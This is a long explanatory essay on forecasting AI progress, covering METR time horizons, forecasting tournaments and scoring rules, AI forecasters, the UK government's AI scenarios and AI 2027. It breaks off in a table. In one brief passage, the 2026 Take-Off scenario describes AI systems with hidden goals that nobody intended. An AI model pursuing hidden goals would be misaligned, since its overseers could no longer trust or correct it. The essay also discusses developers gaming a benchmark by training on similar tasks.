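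Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, roughly what the three-month rate gives, if anyone could still measure it.

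The next record was too uncertain to show which forecaster was right. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, set it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Three months after February, the fast rate predicts about 24 hours and the slow historical rate about 16, both well within that interval.

### What the curve leaves out

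METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. METR finds similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An accountancy firm therefore can't use the main curve to work out the length of the tasks AI could do in its own office.

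Even within software, a horizon gives little idea of which tasks a model can do. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon also depends on the required reliability. According to a forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's horizon shrank to 25 minutes if it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

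Most jobs are messier than the tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original 2025 study no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, but work that needs judgement is still a weak point. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing a new test for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, although the newest models came much closer to the required standard than models had a year earlier.

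Results also depend on who is using the model and for what. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on work their staff gave to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Both sides of the comparison are estimates, since METR had not measured these models directly. Some of the work in the companies' data may also have been impossible for anyone, but even a large correction for that would leave a wide gap.

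METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tested how changing models affects people's work. Researchers had eight hours to make a machine-learning script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain is large, but it comes from a single task.

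Effects on society are even harder to predict from the curve. A model that can do longer cybersecurity tasks can help a hospital find the holes in its network or help a criminal exploit them. A longer horizon makes both uses more likely, but forecasters can't tell from it which will increase more.

### How extrapolations fail

A test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest questions. When the best systems answer nearly all of them, the test is saturated, and scores stop rising even if ability keeps improving. Sarma and colleagues say that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They also warn of contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and scores rise without a matching gain in ability. Someone extending a benchmark trend can therefore underestimate or overestimate progress.

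METR's suite ran into the first problem in early 2026. It had 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Mythos Preview's reported time horizon was 16 hours, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at least that long. METR now warns on its website that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Adding harder tasks solves this only if each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The three-month doubling time is measured from 4 minutes, so that easy stretch might explain some of it, but probably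 not much. In the March 2025 paper that introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) put the best models at around 50 minutes, and going from there to 12 hours in 11 months also means doubling about every three months.

Cotra raises a deeper doubt about time horizons for very long tasks. Debugging a single fault is hard to split among several people, but a project that would take one person a year nearly always splits into parts that a team can do in parallel. An AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might then manage much larger projects by dividing them up, in which case a horizon of 1,000 hours would mean little. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing the work is itself difficult, but could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

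A trend can also break while the measure remains sound. Computer processors got faster for decades partly because their clock speeds rose, but in the mid-2000s clock speeds largely stopped rising because the chips got too hot. Transistor counts kept growing, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Forecasts that extrapolated transistor counts therefore held up better than those that extrapolated clock speed. Broader measures are safer to extrapolate because they can keep improving when one source of progress runs out and another replaces it.

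The data before a break may contain no sign of it. The early part of an S-shaped curve, which levels off at some ceiling, looks like exponential growth. METR does not fit such a curve to its time horizons because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to name a ceiling, but they don't rule one out. For judging whether growth will level off, evidence about the causes of the trend, such as how much electricity and training data remain, is more useful than another point on the curve.

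Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law became a target for the chip industry, which from the 1990s published roadmaps of what each coming generation of chips would require. Lithography companies could invest years ahead because they expected chipmakers to be ready to buy their machines, and chipmakers planned on the machines being ready. The law was therefore accurate partly because firms worked to keep to it. This made the forecast more useful to anyone buying computers, but weaker evidence that technologies improve steadily by themselves. The trend also came to depend on the industry's willingness to pay for it.

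Sarma and colleagues list this effect among the limitations of AI forecasting. AI companies and their investors can also see the time-horizon curve, and a company that expects its rivals to stay on it has a reason to spend whatever it takes to keep up. A company can also try to raise the measure directly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the task suite behind the 2025 trend had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where that year's best models were improving. A developer could have lengthened a model's measured horizon considerably by training it on similar tasks, without making it much better at anything else.

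## Probability forecasts of specific events

A trend line needs past measurements, and an event that has never happened has none. Before 2025, for example, no AI system had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, so forecasters had no medals to plot. They can still give such an event a probability, and a planner can use the number. If an attack that would cost £1 billion has a 5 per cent chance of happening, a measure certain to prevent it is worth up to about £50 million.

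### From a question to a number

Organisers first write a question with resolution rules, which set what will count as a yes, who will judge it and by what date. Small details in the wording can decide the answer. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Dan Mayland, who answered the question, works with the institute and is a superforecaster, meaning his record in forecasting tournaments places him among the most accurate participants. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he describes starting with the wording. He considered whether the official definition of a driverless car might change before 2030, and whether Tesla and Uber would publish their figures as openly as Waymo does.

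Some questions go wrong anyway. Metaculus, a forecasting site, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament it ran in early 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

Each participant then makes an estimate, usually starting from how often similar things have happened or how fast they have been changing. Driverless cars provided 0.27 per cent of the trips at the end of 2024, and Mayland judged that the share was doubling every year. Three doublings give 2.2 per cent in 2027, and six give 17.3 per cent in 2030. Mayland then ran a "pre-mortem", imagining that the forecast had failed and working out why. A bad accident could bring a regulatory backlash, and a single year without growth would halve the 2030 figure. Growth might also be faster if Tesla turned many existing cars into driverless taxis at once. Mayland kept the forecast of annual doubling, although the panel's median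 expert expected 7.3 per cent by 2027.

In many tournaments, participants next read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts. The organisers then combine the forecasts, usually by taking the median. If five people give an event 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 per cent, the median is 10 and the mean is about 19, so one very confident person affects the median less than the mean. Combining forecasts works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but it does not remove mistakes that everyone shares.

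### Scoring a forecast

Once the organisers know what happened, they score the forecasts. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950, for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

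The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

The logarithmic score is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right. It falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

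In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in which year an AI would first win gold at the Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent probability, and domain experts forecasting in their own fields had given it 8.6 per cent. The table shows how both score as yes-or-no forecasts, and how they would have scored if no AI had won.

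| Probability of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier score if AI had not won | Logarithmic score if AI had not won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| 8.6% (domain experts) | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −0.09 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The two groups did almost equally badly on the Brier score, since both forecasts were close to as wrong as possible. The logarithmic score separates them more because it depends on the ratio between their probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the other group's. That ratio often matters most for rare disasters. A planner who puts the risk at 8.6 per cent should be willing to spend nearly four times as much on prevention as one who puts it at 2.3 per cent. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one very bad miss can dominate a forecaster's average over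 dozens of questions.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier and logarithmic scores by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70 per cent likely. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 70 per cent would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100 per cent only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the difference, which lowers the expected penalty for the 70 per cent forecast to 0.21 and leaves the other at 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

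A bad score on one question is weak evidence of bad judgement. Events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, and if no AI had won gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored better than the experts. Researchers need many questions to tell an unlucky forecaster from a poor one. They can then check, for instance, whether about one in ten of the events that a forecaster called 10 per cent likely happened.

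### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some covering the next few years and others the rest of the century. Participants worked through four stages of estimating and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

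By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Besides the Olympiad, they had forecast results on three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters gave the results that AI systems achieved probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, and experts gave them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Across all four outcomes, the averages were 9.7 per cent for superforecasters and 24.6 per cent for experts.

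If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. They were not independent, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models could produce all of them. The results therefore look more like one large mistake than four separate ones. This is still a problem for planners, since a mistake about the general pace of AI would make every AI forecast in the set unreliable.

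Forecasters instead overestimated progress on some climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

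Forecasters made a similar mixture of errors in an earlier tournament on the site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 of its questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto warned against reading much into the pattern, partly because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI. The results are therefore only weak evidence that forecasters expect too little of software and too much of anything people must build or organise.

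Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

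Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion barely moved either side, which was less than the organisers had hoped. The researchers suspect that people look harder for evidence that suits them when the forecast can't be checked for decades. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

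The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100, so short-run accuracy gives an official little basis for choosing among views of long-run danger. The experts did come closer than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, which slightly favours their sense of AI's speed. This is hardly evidence about AI's danger, because a person can be right that models will pass an exam and wrong about whether they will harm anyone.

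### An expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The Forecasting Research Institute began asking for forecasts more often in June 2025, when it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey it plans to repeat monthly until 2028. The panel began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consulted only one expert would therefore miss much of the variation.

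In its second round, in August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts gave 95 per cent or more, and another tenth gave 10 per cent or less.

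On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several programs that check proofs line by line. OpenAI had in September released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

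The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, even though AI helped to prove the best-known open problem in mathematics a year before the deadline. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which cannot happen until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. Mayland noticed this rule in 2025 and gave 2027 only 2 per cent. If the answer is no, that forecast will have an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and the median expert's forecast of 10 per cent will also score well, at 0.01.

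The 2030 forecast has not been resolved. If the Clay institute accepts either solution by then, the median expert's 20 per cent will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40 per cent will score 0.36. But the institute took about seven years to accept the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would push acceptance past 2030. Alpöge also released the proof as computer code without a conventional paper, so the two-year waiting period may not have started.

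The low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 therefore reflect opinions about both what AI would be able to do and how quickly a committee would act. In their written reasons, some experts cited the two-year rule, and others argued that the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond current kinds of AI. Without the small print, readers could easily mistake the 10 per cent for a forecast of AI's mathematical ability alone.

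Different rules produced different forecasts of nearly the same event. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof would probably fail the first condition because, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

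On questions with less complicated rules, the panel has clearly underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on a coding test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had 15 problems and the model solved five, according to a reader's comment on the post.

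Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with events. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a member of the panel, expected AI to score 32 per cent on the research-level maths test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The score in September was 94 per cent. The misses were mainly about AI capabilities and revenue, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or national income by this point.

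### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on the questions researchers use to compare them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found no statistically significant difference between several leading AI entries and superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The human data in that comparison are limited. Superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, and *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 57 prediction-market questions carry as much weight in their overall score as 521 questions drawn from databases.

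Metaculus runs a live contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The score on each question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026. A 20-point lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome about a fifth more probability than the AI team did, and a lead of 0.26 is too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

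Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives reasons for caution. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but its main point seems right. Many benchmark questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where an AI system has plenty of data to use. No benchmark of this kind tests whether a forecaster can think of the right question to ask.

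### Questions nobody asked

When someone expects a large change but doesn't know what form it will take, thinking of the right question matters a great deal. Forecasters can give probabilities only to events that somebody has described, so the question's author has to name the form in advance. If nobody does, nobody makes a forecast, and no forecaster's score suffers for the omission.

The organisers of a forecasting tournament in 1906 would probably have asked about the dust, speed and accidents caused by cars. Lord Montagu would have scored well on dust, and failing to foresee car-dependent suburbs would not have lowered anyone's score, because no question would have covered them. The published accuracy figures would have looked excellent, but a town planner who relied on them would have prepared for very little of what cars did to towns.

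Suppose ten developments will matter over the next five years and the question-writers have thought of four. A forecaster who answers perfectly gets a perfect score but gives the official no warning of the other six. The score would be the same if the writers had thought of nine, because it measures accuracy only on the questions asked. There is no matching measure of how much those questions left out. Retrospectives of technology assessments have the same gap.

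Even a good forecasting question can leave out the form a change will take. The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems asked about an event that happened much sooner than most members expected, but it did not cover what an AI-assisted proof would look like. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code, which would take a person more than a year and a half to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Journals and prize committees now have to decide what to do with such proofs, and a probability of "solved by 2030" could not have helped them prepare. Several panel members gave some idea of the form by naming Navier–Stokes as the likely first problem, but they did so in their written reasons, which no scoring rule grades, and they expected Google DeepMind rather than OpenAI to solve it.

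Forecasters can respond to this objection by asking broader questions, asking many more of them, and repeating them at short intervals. Each of these helps to some extent.

A broader question can cover events that nobody has imagined. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths would occur by 2030, without naming a disease. Both groups expected about two. A health ministry can use that number to decide how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, but not to choose a vaccine.

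Answers to broader questions are harder to use and to check. The panel has twice estimated AI's overall impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. So the experts, on average, expect AI to matter about as much as electricity. An official could have guessed that, and the estimate doesn't show whom AI will affect or how.

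No outside event settles a question like that, so the Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks panelists to predict how the panel itself will vote later. The average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to say, in 2030, that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress matched reality best. Early reports wrongly said that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the error, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now uses corrected wording.

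Asking more questions makes it more likely that one of them will describe the change that happens. AI systems make this much more practical. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and AI systems answered within 90 minutes. But if the question writers share the same assumptions, a thousand questions may miss the same possibilities as a hundred. Writing questions automatically doesn't solve this problem. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench draws half its question types from existing databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. Those databases cover only what somebody has already decided to record. Researchers can also make forecasts conditional on a scenario, or group small questions into clusters around a large one, but a person still has to think of the scenario or the cluster.

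Updating often is probably the best of the three answers, because the question-writers can learn from events. The panel's organisers sometimes ask members an open question, such as what limits AI systems' thinking, and then turn the most common answers into questions with resolution rules for the next round. If someone notices a new kind of accident in March, the panel could have estimated by May how likely it is to spread. However, a worry that only one expert has may never become a question, because the organisers use only the common answers.

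Even a monthly survey can lag behind progress in AI. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Frequent updating suits harms that build up gradually, as congestion and car-dependent suburbs did over decades, but it gives little warning of a harm that does most of its damage within weeks of the first sign.

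## Scenario planning

Scenario planners concentrate on describing what might happen, a step that probability forecasters take for granted. They write several contrasting scenarios and ask how a plan would fare in each. Some writers instead use "scenario" for a single detailed story that is their best guess at what will happen. People have written both kinds about AI. A set of scenarios should be judged by how well it covers the range of what might happen, and a best guess by whether it comes true.

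### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn, who co-wrote the 1967 list of 100 innovations, became known at RAND in the 1950s for writing out how a nuclear war might start and what each side might do next. He used stories because there was no record of past nuclear wars to extrapolate from.

Royal Dutch Shell is the first company recorded as using scenarios, starting in the late 1960s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in Harvard Business Review in 1985. The team's early scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties about oil. Wack thought they were useless because managers learned from them only that the future was uncertain.

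Wack then looked for parts of the future that were already settled. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect a flood within days. Shell's planners found a similar basis for prediction in the interests of the oil-exporting countries. They studied these countries one by one and found that those with the largest reserves had little use for more income, and so had good reason to leave oil in the ground until its price rose, even as demand kept growing. Prices could stay low only if several unlikely things happened together, including huge new discoveries and a willingness among exporters to pump oil against their own interests.

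In 1972, Shell's planners warned managers of a large rise in the oil price and explained why exporters could impose one. They expected it around 1975, when the companies' price agreement with the Gulf states was due to run out. But war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in October 1973, Arab exporters cut supplies, and by January 1974 the official price had roughly quadrupled. The planners had not foreseen the war or the embargo.

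The warning was still useful because a refinery takes years to build, and a manager who already took a price rise seriously could cancel one sooner than a rival who expected prices to fall back. Wack reported that Shell adjusted faster than its competitors. But he ran the exercise himself, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without it. The story made the method famous anyway, and by 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios.

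### How the British government built its AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, in a hurry, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team began by listing 27 things that would matter a great deal and that nobody could be sure of, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves. It then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

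- capability, or what AI systems can do;
- access, or who controls the systems and who can get hold of them;
- safety, or whether developers can make the systems reliable and controllable;
- use, or how widely people and businesses adopt them;
- cooperation, or how well countries work together.

The team also built every scenario on four trends that it thought were fairly certain: the best models would keep improving, a few companies would stay at or near the front, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more online services would rely on machine learning.

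For each uncertainty, the team wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems would improve gradually and only respond to people's requests. At the high end, they would set their own goals, improve themselves and act in the physical world. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, far too many for a policy workshop.

To shorten the list, the team paired each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties and rejected the pairs that did not make sense together. Each of the 40 pairs appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so rejecting one removes all eight. This left 13 combinations. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a story for each. The table gives the scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

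| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario, powerful open-source models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. In the "Wild West" scenario, many groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and criminals have tools built for crime. In the "Knife's Edge" scenario, the whole economy comes to depend on systems that may be too general for anyone to test fully.

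All five scenarios are deliberately difficult, and none scores above 3 for cooperation. The team left out new British policy so that officials could add their own and see what difference it made, and most of the experts thought that AI would go well only if governments acted. The team also left out largely benign futures. Someone who mistook the five scenarios for the full range of likely futures would therefore be more pessimistic than the team was.

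### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026. It now has six uncertainties, because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. A score of 1 now means the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 describes systems much better than those of 2026.

The five new scenarios follow three paths for AI capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. Employers are cautious in Slow Burn, and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, which spreads the economic benefits but also helps attackers. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could do. In Augmented Growth, workers keep a role and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy,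 many workers lose their jobs and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI surpasses human experts at nearly everything from 2029, the United States controls access to it, and the systems have hidden goals that nobody intended.

As before, the team includes no response from the British government. It also gives no probabilities, and treats estimating them as outside its scope.

Officials are meant to use the scenarios in three ways. They can choose a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there, which planners call backcasting. They can test a policy against all five scenarios. They can also imagine a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone relied on, and ask how it would disrupt their plans.

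Suppose a department plans to process benefit claims with an AI system from one American company, on a ten-year contract. In Slow Burn, the system works but needs frequent human checks, so the department must keep more staff than it planned. In Open Frontier, a cheaper system soon does the same job, and attackers are a bigger worry. In Transformation Economy, the supplier can raise its price because the department has no alternative. In Take-Off, the department might lose access to the system, or keep access to one it should not trust.

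The plan has a different problem in each of these futures, but a right to change supplier and a trained reserve of human staff would help in most of them. An official might have thought of both without scenarios, but the exercise gives a reason to pay for them now and a way to explain the expense to a colleague who expects AI progress to go smoothly.

The Department of Health and Social Care has tried the method on real policy. Its staff took high AI capability as given, dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, and extended the other three with help from clinicians, regulators and other outsiders. They argued that advanced AI would exist anyway, so the important question for the health service was how Britain would use it. Assuming that advanced AI will exist is a probability judgement, even without a number, and events since June make it look reasonable. But a hospital that trained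 fewer radiologists because it expected very capable AI would need to know how it would cope in Slow Burn, which the exercise did not examine.

### What the 2023 scenarios caught and missed

The 2023 scenarios, which run to 2030, can fairly be judged by whether events up to 2026 fell within the range they covered. They were never offered as predictions, so it would be unfair to grade them like the dated forecasts of 1967.

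Several of the scenarios' broad themes have held up. The team expected AI to worsen existing harms, and in 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The low scores for cooperation also look right, since the 2026 team describes international AI governance as increasingly fragmented. But many well-informed people in 2023 would have named the same themes. Nobody recorded what a typical official expected at the time, so the scenarios, like Kahn and Wiener's list, have no baseline to be judged against.

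The scenarios' lowest level of AI capability for 2030 was too low. It was a system that waits for a request and works under human oversight, but by early 2026, AI agents were already planning and completing long tasks with little help. An official who used this as the cautious case would have been relying on an outcome that was out of date about four years early. The 2026 team replaced the AI Disappoints scenario with Slow Burn partly because it now thinks AI is unlikely "to conclusively disappoint".

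The range of scenarios was poorly structured on access to AI, because the team had to choose between a future in which a few big companies control AI and one in which open models and small firms flourish. By 2026 a handful of companies still led, but Chinese firms were giving away models that were only a few months behind. Someone who had scored each scenario as either closed or open could not have recorded this mixture.

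The coherence test probably caused another miss. In 2023 the experts thought that wide use of AI went most naturally with safe systems, because people and businesses would avoid systems they did not trust, so their scenario with the widest use scored 4 for safety. The 2026 version of that scenario, now called Take-Off, scores 1, and in it countries rush to adopt unsafe systems for fear of falling behind. Experts who reject a combination as incoherent rely on their own theory of how people will behave, which may be wrong. The 2026 team has flagged a similar assumption of its own, that more capable AI will generally mean wider adoption.

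The 2023 team also wrote "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, people grow less sociable because artificial companions meet their social needs. A version of this appears in Slow Burn, the mildest of the 2026 scenarios, where many young people depend on AI for friendship, therapy and romance. The team had thought of the right form of harm in 2023 but badly misjudged how likely it was. Still, an official who read the wildcards would at least have had the idea, whereas a forecasting tournament would probably never have included the question.

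### AI 2027: one story that aims to be right

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in the other, more hopeful one it slows down.

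Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of companies and governments. In 2021, Kokotajlo had written a similar story about the years to 2026. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the 2021 story as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

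The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. The authors chose 2027 because it was the most likely year, but they thought a later date was more likely than not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 48 per cent after that or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 25 per cent chance of happening by the end of that year, and the median is 2029. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication. The group considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of work and change little.

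### How the 2025 predictions turned out

Because *AI 2027* contained dates and numbers, it could be checked against events. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, graded its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast each quantity was changing in the real world compared with the story, and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

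| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
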